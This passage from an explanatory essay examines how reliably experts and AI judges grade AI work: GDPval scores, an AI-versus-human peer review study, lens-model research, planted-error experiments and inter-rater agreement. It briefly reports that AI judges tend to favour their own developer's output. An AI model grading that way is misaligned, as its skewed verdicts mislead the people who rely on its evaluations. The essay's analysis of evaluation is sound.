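where M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, w the win rate, and H the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model. GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times faster than a professional, but after reviews and repairs the whole process is only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the process would be slower than doing without AI.

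This formula uses the win rate as the chance that the professional can use the work. Nearly half of GPT-5's losses were usable, so the formula is too pessimistic about losses. It is also too optimistic about wins, because it assumes that a review of under two hours finds every serious error. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Later scores, and who gives them

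Scores have risen quickly. In April 2026, seven months after the original results, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with human professionals. The professionals won the other 15.1%, down from 52.4% against Claude Opus 4.1.

The severity of a model's losses matters more as models improve. If GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic as often as GPT-5's, less than half a percent of its deliverables would be catastrophic. But there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion. Developers can fix ugly slides fairly easily, and if that is what they fixed, a larger share of the remaining losses will be serious errors.

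Who did the grading also matters. Human experts graded the original 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend that method. Because human grading is slow and expensive, they also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, and the researchers cite evidence that models often favour their own output. A score of 84.9% from professionals would therefore be stronger evidence than the same score from an OpenAI model judging another OpenAI model, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of judge gave it.

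OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, but its economists still use the test. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar examined whether businesses use higher-scoring models more. They compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved at each department's work with how much faster that department's use of the most advanced models grew. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

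That is a weak relationship. It accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and if there were no relationship, a sample of 19 departments would still show a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Usage is also a doubtful measure of competent work. People will keep using a model whose errors they haven't noticed, so merely plausible work could raise both the score and usage.

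The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a variant called GDPval-AA, in which an AI model does the judging. The firm has reported its results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. A high rating means that the AI judge tends to prefer one model's work to that of other models. Unlike OpenAI's percentage, an Elo rating among models doesn't show how the work compares with a professional's, so a rise in one shouldn't be treated as a rise in the other. For example, if every model made the same inflation error, their Elo ratings wouldn't change.

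Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among the additional evaluations that don't count towards the firm's main index. AA-Briefcase, which does count, combines comparisons of task success, analytical quality and presentation quality. Scoring these separately at least makes it possible to see whether a model wins on its analysis or its presentation.

### AI-written peer reviews

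Peer review is a form of expert judgment. Specialists read an unpublished paper and report its faults, which helps the researchers revise it and a journal's editor decide whether to publish it. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers released a comparison of AI and human reviews. The result was so lopsided that it drew much criticism within days.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews deliberately chosen to be strong. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at King's own institute that gives academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. It pays outside experts well, asks them to read the whole paper, and tells them to write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the review they received as high or very high quality.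 King and Worthington collected 134 rapidPeer reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. In one version, Claude had only the paper and the instructions the human reviewers had received. In another, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5. It saw each pair of reviews twice, in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever text comes first. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. As EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports, the AI review won 132 times. In the other two pairs GPT-5.5 changed its mind when the order changed, and the human review never won. (One of the paper's charts appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the researchers don't explain the difference.)

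An AI judge might favor AI reviews for their style or length. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and also compared reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. So neither wording nor length can explain most of the result.

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 95%, which is wide but still well above half.

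The editors hadn't read the papers, though. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that they couldn't judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper closely. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) collects further complaints from other academics: that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that an AI model had come up with the categories used to compare the reviews.

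Li's objection is serious for a preference test. A review might complain that a paper never tested its results on a second dataset when the paper did so on page 19. An editor who has only the review can't know the complaint is wrong, so it will look like a sharp observation. GDPval's graders at least had the reference files. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews without the papers at first. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers later gave it the full manuscripts, and that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

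King and Worthington's strongest evidence is their separate check of accuracy. They compared the claims in each review with the manuscript and counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. In the AI reviews written without web search, 5.5% of assessments were wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% in the human reviews (152 of 956). The AI reviews also contained no invented sources. The editors had therefore mostly preferred the more accurate kind of review, even though they had no way to check its accuracy.

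This audit kept claims that nobody could verify in the totals but didn't count them as errors, so a reviewer who made many vague remarks would look more accurate than one who made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. A review could also score perfectly by correctly listing thirty small faults while missing a fatal one. There is some evidence that AI reviews tend to do this. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, organisers added an AI review to the human reviews of almost 23,000 papers and surveyed the authors. Li reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity as the AI's three main faults.

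Authors know their own papers better than any editor does, so they can more easily notice a false or trivial criticism. But they also have an interest in the outcome, and Li concedes that they may prefer the review that asks them to do less. In another study that Li describes, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Comparisons by other judges have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another at a cardiology journal, in which two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences in the models and the judges probably each explain some of this disagreement.

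Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built their own AI reviewer and had expert scientists judge each comment in a review. This is more laborious, but it makes it harder for a polished review to win on its overall impression, because the scientist has to decide whether each criticism is right. On the full review, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is far below the Harvard result, but GPT-5.2 is an older model than Claude Opus 4.8, and the best of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single one.

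## How accurately experts judge quality

In a preference test, the experts' verdict is the measure of quality. Psychologists have spent about seventy years checking expert judgments against results, mostly judgments about patients, investments and job applicants, and have found a great deal of error. They have also developed a method for splitting a judge's error into parts, which works for judgments of deliverables as well as of patients.

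### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that people can rarely observe directly what they want to know. A doctor infers an illness from symptoms, and a client infers the quality of a valuation from what is on the page. In Brunswik's lens model, the observable evidence consists of cues, and the thing being inferred is the criterion. Each cue has some real relationship with the criterion and some influence on the judge. The judge is accurate to the extent that the cues' influence matches their relationship with the criterion.

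To study valuations this way, a researcher would collect a hundred or so whose accuracy somebody had already established. The researcher would score each one on a few cues, such as whether the cash flows and the discount rate treat inflation alike, how many scenarios there are, and how tidy the tables look. Then the researcher would fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. The first predicts how accurate a valuation is, and the second predicts what rating a particular judge will give it. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

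r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every letter stands for a correlation.

- r, or achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion. It measures the judge's validity.
- Re is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the criterion. It shows how much the cues reveal about quality when a formula weights them as well as it can.
- Rs is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judge's actual ratings. It is low if the judge gives similar work different ratings on different days.
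- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if the judge has noticed something real that the researcher's list of cues leaves out, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't express.

Suppose G is 0.7, Re and Rs are both 0.8, and C is zero. Then r is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.45, even though no single part of the judge's performance looks bad. If quality and ratings both follow bell curves, such a judge has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance, or about 65%, of picking the better of two randomly chosen pieces of work. The chance is lower when the two pieces are close in quality.

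A judge who applied the same weights with perfect consistency would raise r to 0.56, and one who also weighted every cue correctly would reach 0.8, the highest r possible with a weighted sum of those cues.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics from 78 works published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments.

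| | r | G | Re | Rs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 tasks | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 200 tasks with novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 27 tasks with experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A judge with an r of 0.55 would pick the better of two pieces about 69% of the time. The experts' average is lower than the novices', but the difference isn't statistically significant, and the experts had less predictable tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for predictability, they found no reliable difference in accuracy, although the experts were more consistent.

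The last column is more favourable to experts. Their C of 0.17 suggests that they were using real information that the researchers hadn't recorded. Comparing judges with formulas that imitate them also supports this. Replacing the average judge with the formula that predicts that judge's ratings raises r from 0.55 to 0.64, because a formula is consistent. For experts, the same replacement raises r only from 0.49 to about 0.51, because they nearly make up for their inconsistency by noticing things that aren't in the formula.

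These averages may slightly understate everyone's accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2013) criticizes earlier summaries of this research for not correcting for measurement error. If researchers measure the criterion badly, even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes.

A more serious difficulty for blind expert tests is that all these numbers depend on the population of work being judged. Suppose that in valuations by people, tidy tables have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, because careful people tend to be careful about both. A judge who consistently rated valuations on tidiness alone would have an r of 0.5, about as good as the average expert in the table. If the same judge then rated valuations from a machine whose tables are equally likely to be tidy whether its sums are right or wrong, the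 judge's r would fall to zero, even though the method hadn't changed. So a finance expert's record with colleagues' valuations isn't enough to show how well that expert would judge a machine's.

### Psychologists, secretaries and formulas

In the 1950s, psychologists often looked for brain damage with the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies a set of geometric figures. In *The Effectiveness of Clinicians' Judgments*, Lewis Goldberg (1959) showed the drawings of 30 patients, half of whom had brain damage, to staff psychologists, psychology trainees, and hospital secretaries with no training in the test, and asked them which patients had brain damage. The staff psychologists were right 65% of the time, the trainees 70%, and the secretaries 67%. A leading authority on the test, who went through the drawings slowly, scored 83%. This is only one person and thirty drawings, but it suggests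 that the drawings contained information the staff psychologists missed.

*Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984) compared how well five clinical psychologists, five interns and a formula could identify people with brain damage from 24 intelligence test records. Twelve of the records came from people whose brain damage had been confirmed by medical tests, surgery or autopsy. The psychologists had an average of almost 14 years' experience. The formula used only whether a person's IQ was higher or lower than their education would suggest, and whether it was higher or lower than their occupation would suggest. It classified 83.3% of the records correctly, compared with 62.5% for the interns and 58.3% for the psychologists.

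The two human scores look worse than they are because Leli and Filskov credited a group with a correct answer only if at least four of its five members got the record right. Under that rule, five people who were each right 75% of the time, independently of each other, would score about 63%, and five people tossing coins would score 19%. So Leli and Filskov were too harsh in describing unaided clinical judgment as no better than chance. In the more informative individual results, the formula beat all five psychologists and four of the five interns, and tied with the fifth intern.

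When the raters went through the records again with the formula's answer printed on each one, only one of the ten beat the formula, by a single record. The psychologists knew the formula had usually been accurate, but they overruled it often enough to do worse than it overall.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Robyn Dawes summarises it in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). To predict how highly professors will rate a new PhD, for example, one can give the candidate's test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to an experienced person, or put numbers for all three into a formula. The studies Meehl reviewed favoured the formula. Dawes also reviewed evidence that a formula may beat the experienced person even if nobody has worked out the best weights for it.

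The criterion in that example is the opinion of other professors, so it could share their biases. But formulas have also done well against firmer criteria. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas and other fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person, perhaps because an interview provides many vivid cues of little value.

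In the game theory study, too, a simple statistical model could identify GPT-5's questions, while the judges barely could. But a formula isn't an obvious replacement for the judges in a blind test. Someone has to fit it to past cases with known outcomes, and for most deliverables no such collection exists. A person also has to score the cues the formula uses, and someone who can't tell whether two interest rates match will score that cue incorrectly.

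### Rosenhan's hospitals

The most famous evidence against expert judgment in psychiatry is probably the least reliable. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, published in *Science* in 1973, the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy volunteers went to psychiatric hospitals and complained of voices saying "thud", "empty" and "hollow" (Undark, 2019). On that complaint alone, 12 hospitals admitted them, usually with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. According to the paper, they behaved normally once inside, but the staff kept them for 19 days on average.

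Rosenhan also described a second experiment, in which he warned a teaching hospital that impostors would try to get in over the next three months. He said he sent none, but for 41 of the 193 patients who arrived, at least one member of staff was highly confident that the patient was a fake.

For *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan tried to find the volunteers from Rosenhan's study. She had once received a wrong psychiatric diagnosis, with nearly tragic results, and had set out to support the study. According to Social Science Space, she was shocked to realise that Rosenhan had embellished much of the data and may well have made some of it up. She could trace only one of the other seven volunteers, as well as a ninth whom Rosenhan had dropped from the study and who had found his hospital helpful. She also obtained the notes from Rosenhan's own admission. According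 to these, he had told the doctor much more than he reported in the paper, including that he had covered his ears with copper pots to keep the voices out and had thought about suicide, so admitting him was a sensible precaution.

Even if every word of the paper were true, it would be poor evidence about diagnosis. The psychiatrist Seymour Kety replied at the time that if he secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it up in an emergency room, the staff would treat him for a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that doctors can't diagnose ulcers. Doctors trust patients' accounts of their symptoms because almost all patients report them honestly. This defence is weaker for someone who approves a faulty AI valuation, because a finance expert can recalculate a price, while a psychiatrist can't check directly whether a patient hears voices.

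### Fund managers, analysts and interviewers

In finance, expert judgment can be checked against market prices every trading day. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* for 2024 found that 65% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 that year, almost the same as the average since the count began in 2001. A good record also predicts little about a fund's later results. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) found that costs and a tendency for rising shares to keep rising explained nearly all the persistence in funds' results, except that the worst funds tended to stay bad.

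Fund managers who don't beat the market may still be able to tell a good company from a bad one. Managers compete with each other, and together they own so much of the market that they can't all beat it, even before costs. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, 2004) showed that results needn't persist even if some managers are skilful, because investors put money into a successful manager's fund until it is too big to keep beating the market. Fund returns therefore measure whether a manager knows something that other professionals don't, and even a very competent manager may not.

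Analysts' price targets are closer to the valuations in Fernández's collection. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Exhibit Differential Target Price Forecasting Ability?* (Mark Bradshaw, Lawrence Brown and Kelly Huang, 2013) compared analysts' twelve-month price targets with actual share prices. At the end of the twelve months, 38% of shares were at or above their target, and the targets were wrong by an average of 45%. Much of that error must come from news that nobody could have known when the analyst wrote the report. In the lens model, this means Re is low, so even an analyst who weighted every cue perfectly would often be wrong.

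Job interviewers also have to make a forecast. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated a correlation of 0.51 between ratings from structured interviews and later job performance. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide. The correlation was 0.38 for unstructured interviews, which are more like a conversation.

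Both figures included a large statistical adjustment. Employers can measure performance only in the people they hire. If they hire only applicants who interview well, those people's interview scores are fairly similar, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants, so researchers raise it to compensate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had raised it far too much. They estimate correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

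On those figures, an interviewer who chats freely with two random applicants will pick the better worker about 56% of the time, and one who follows a script and a scoring guide will do so about 64% of the time. Sackett and colleagues lowered their estimates for most selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20, and the structured interview still ranked highest. The estimates may change again, since In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth have objected to the new method. But structured interviews do better in both the old and new figures, which suggests that test designers can get more accurate judgments from the same people by giving them a better procedure. The criterion is again partly opinion, since "job performance" in most of these studies means a supervisor's rating.

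### When expertise is real

Karelaia and Hogarth mention two studies at opposite extremes of expert accuracy. Thomas Stewart, Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart (1997) found that weather forecasters predicted temperatures very accurately. Hillel Einhorn (1972) had pathologists examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rate how severe each case was. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived.

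James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, tried to explain such differences through the task rather than the person. He listed astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges, grain inspectors and accountants among the experts who tend to perform well, and psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers among those who tend to perform badly. Auditors and physicians are on both lists. Shanteau argued that experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when what they judge doesn't change, when the task recurs, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right.

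Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were excellent. After several years of trying to work out where they disagreed, they concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn them. Firefighters have both, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts have neither. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler say the field has reached a clear consensus since the 1990s, despite its reputation for a feud between sceptics and admirers of experts.

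The evidence that feedback improves judgment is more mixed than the consensus suggests. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, judges averaged 0.60 in tasks that gave them a chance to learn over repeated trials and 0.44 in the others, and the gap remained after adjustment for how predictable the tasks were. But simply telling people the outcome after each judgment had no detectable benefit, while telling them how the cues relate to the criterion did help. That makes sense when outcomes are noisy. A valuer who sees a company sell for less than expected can't tell whether the discount rate was wrong or the buyer was good at haggling, but a colleague who says "your growth rate includes inflation and your discount rate doesn't" teaches the valuer a cue they can use in later valuations.

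Judging a deliverable has several of the features that Shanteau associates with good expert judgment. A spreadsheet is a thing rather than a person, it doesn't change while it is being judged, and a judge can examine its parts separately. Feedback is less dependable. The investment bank that undervalued the Ukrainian company may never have learned of its mistake, and people who rarely learn of such mistakes in their own work have had little practice spotting them in other people's.

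Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be expert at one part of their job and poor at another without knowing where the boundary is. They gave the example of auditors, who may be very good with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much less good at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a financial analyst with 14 years' experience is probably good at some parts of finance, but these may not include finding errors in other people's valuations.

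### Forecasting and inspecting

Most of the studies above have a weakness as evidence about blind tests. They ask people to predict what a patient, a share or an employee will do, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. The €263 million valuation, by contrast, is already wrong, and the finished spreadsheet in front of the grader contains the proof. In lens-model terms, Re can be close to 1 for work of this kind, because the right cues are enough to determine whether it is correct.

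This objection is correct about fund managers and job interviews. It is less convincing against the brain damage studies, because the psychologists were judging whether patients had brain damage when they took the test, not predicting anything. They had the same test records as the formula, which got 20 out of 24 right, and they did worse. Einhorn's pathologists did have to forecast survival, but the biopsies contained useful information. When Einhorn put the pathologists' own scores for particular features of each biopsy into a formula, it predicted survival to some extent. The pathologists had seen the relevant features but failed to combine them into a useful overall rating.

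Some evidence suggests that judges do better when they search real material for themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average r of 0.62 when judges had to find and assess the cues, and 0.46 when researchers gave them a list of values. Real material probably contains useful details that such lists leave out. But the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole gap.

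Many deliverables also include forecasts. Anyone can check whether a valuation treats inflation consistently, but graders can predict whether the company's cash flows will grow by 3% a year only about as well as analysts can. The same is true of the forecasts in a marketing plan or a legal strategy. An expert could check the consistency of such work almost perfectly, but can't judge its forecasts that accurately.

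Peer review of research has both elements, and there are plenty of data on it. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 research projects that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found that reviewers' scores modestly predicted citations. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicants' earlier record.

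Reviewers seem to be better at recognising bad work than at ranking good work. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) compares reviewers' quality scores with later citations for papers submitted to a large machine learning conference that Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who wrote the study, organised in 2014. The scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. If this pattern holds for other kinds of work, preference tests will become less informative as AI improves, because graders will more often be choosing between two good deliverables.

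*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The manuscripts that editors and reviewers preferred generally went on to receive more citations. But the journals rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Citations measure attention, though, and a paper can be widely cited because it is wrong. To test whether experts notice errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, which is simplest if they insert the errors themselves.

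### Errors planted in manuscripts

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake report of a migraine drug trial, with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. They sent it to all 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 of them returned a review. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejecting the report found 39% of the major errors on average, and the 15 who recommended accepting it found 17%.

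Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn ran a similar experiment at the *British Medical Journal* in the same year. They took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Hiding the authors' names from some of the reviewers made no difference to how many weaknesses they found, but those reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection.

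Training hardly helps either. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers three papers in succession, each with nine major errors. Some reviewers received a day's training or a self-study package after the first paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a small effect.

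These counts probably understate how many errors the reviewers could find, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can already advise the editor and has little reason to look for a third. But that can't explain why the reviewers who recommended acceptance found the fewest errors, even though they had the most reason to keep looking. In Schroter's study, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper had noticed that the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

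People find more errors when that is their only task. For *An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance* (1993), Dennis Galletta and colleagues planted errors in small spreadsheets and asked accountants and business students to look for them. The participants found a little over half. When Raymond Panko repeated the exercise with students in 1999, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. A grader in a preference test probably falls somewhere between journal reviewers and the participants in these two studies, because the grader is asked to decide which work is better, and errors are only one part of that decision.

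Schroter's reviewers noticed a typical major error about 29% of the time. Suppose a grader has the same chance of noticing the inflation error in the €263 million valuation. Three independent graders would all miss it 36% of the time, and a majority would catch it only about one time in five. If graders who miss it choose at random, the correct valuation wins about 64% of individual comparisons. If they instead prefer the wrong valuation for its better risk section, that valuation wins 71%.

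Those figures may be too pessimistic for this particular error. A grader with both valuations has a clue that a journal reviewer lacks, because two prices for the same company that are €120 million apart can't both be right. A conscientious grader will look for the source of the difference, and the discount rate is one of the first places to check. The grader won't have this clue if the professional and the machine have made the same mistake.

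## How far experts agree, and what disagreement does to a score

If one judge prefers the €143 million valuation and another prefers the €263 million one, at least one of them is wrong. So even without a criterion, organisers can learn something about judges' accuracy by having two judges assess the same work and counting how often they disagree.

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two judges reach the same verdict. It can be high even when the judges know nothing. Two people who decide by coin toss will agree about half the time, and two who each approve 95% of cases at random will agree about 90% of the time.

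### Agreement beyond chance

In 1960 Jacob Cohen introduced a measure that allows for this. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the judges' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would produce.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example in which two eye specialists separately examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether an abnormality was severe enough to rule out breeding.

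| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| **A rejects** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The specialists agreed on 53 of the 60 eyes, or 88%. But A approved 58 eyes and B approved 53, and two people approving eyes at random at those rates would agree 85.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18. The specialists rejected eight eyes between them, but both rejected only one of these.

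Percentage agreement is similarly misleading for rare, serious failures in AI work. If two reviewers each marked 3% of deliverables as catastrophic, they would agree on at least 94% of the deliverables, even if they never marked the same one.

Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common each verdict is. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the dogs' results so that approvals and rejections were about equally common, but left the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the same effect in judges whose accuracy stays constant. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of cases whatever the mix of good and bad work. Their kappa, however, will be 0.64 if half the work is good and 0.25 if 95% of it is. Comparisons of kappa between professions are therefore rough.

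### Psychiatry

Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the current edition of its manual of mental disorders, researchers tested the draft diagnoses at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, as they usually would, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports reasonably precise kappas for 15 diagnoses in adults and eight in children and adolescents.

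| Researchers' label | Adults | Children and adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Very good (0.60–0.79) | Major neurocognitive disorder 0.78; post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) 0.67; complex somatic symptom disorder 0.61 | Autism spectrum disorder 0.69; ADHD 0.61 |
| Good (0.40–0.59) | Bipolar I 0.56; binge eating 0.56; borderline personality 0.54; schizoaffective disorder 0.50; mild neurocognitive disorder 0.48; schizophrenia 0.46; alcohol use disorder 0.40 | Avoidant/restrictive food intake 0.48; oppositional defiant disorder 0.40 |
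| Questionable (0.20–0.39) | Mild traumatic brain injury 0.36; major depression 0.28; antisocial personality 0.21; generalised anxiety 0.20 | Major depression 0.28; disruptive mood dysregulation 0.25 |
| Unacceptable (below 0.20) | Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder 0.00 | Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder 0.05; non-suicidal self-injury −0.03 |

The labels are somewhat arbitrary, and the numbers are easier to understand as percentages. At the Houston centre, about 36% of patients had major depression and the kappa was 0.25, which works out to about 65% agreement on whether a patient had it, compared with 54% by chance. For PTSD at the same centre, agreement was about 85%.

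Many patients had several problems at once, which may explain much of this difference. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression and an anxiety disorder, and another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree about PTSD and disagree about the rest. Agreement also varied between centres. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so an average from one group of experts may be a poor guide to another.

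A stricter procedure may improve agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took a structured interview twice. The two interviews agreed about major depression 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These were different people from the DSM-5 patients, so the interview may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

### Hiring and insurance

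Researchers on hiring usually report the correlation between two people's ratings instead of kappa. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 such estimates, covering 32,428 people. The average correlation was 0.74 between interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 between those who interviewed an applicant separately. If ratings follow bell curves, two panel members would put a random pair of applicants in the same order about 77% of the time, and two separate interviewers about 65%.

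An applicant's answers vary between interviews, so separate interviewers are partly judging different evidence. Graders in a blind test all see the same document, just as panel members all see the same interview. But panel members also hear each other's questions, which may bring their ratings closer together, while graders usually work alone.

Supervisors disagree too, even about people they work with. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same employee. The correlation was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. Researchers had for years used a lower estimate of about 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*.

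These figures affect research on job interviews, which mostly tests how well interview scores predict supervisors' ratings. Researchers divide the raw correlation between the two by the square root of the ratings' reliability to allow for the supervisors' errors. A raw correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 with the old reliability estimate and 0.37 with the new one.

In a study described in *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 48 underwriters at a large insurance company set premiums for the same cases. Kahneman explained on the Freakonomics podcast that the researchers measured disagreement by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The typical result was 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter charging $9,500 and another $16,700.

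Executives expected far less disagreement. The median guess among 828 senior executives in various industries was 10%, according to strategy+business's *How noisy is your company* (2021). The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, typically differed by 43%.

By the same measure, the €143 million and €263 million valuations differ by 59%, only slightly more than two typical underwriters do. A grader in a profession where experts routinely differ that much might attribute the gap to a difference of opinion instead of looking for an error.

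### Research

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees that did not see each other's reviews. In 2014, both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. They therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, with a kappa of about 0.33.

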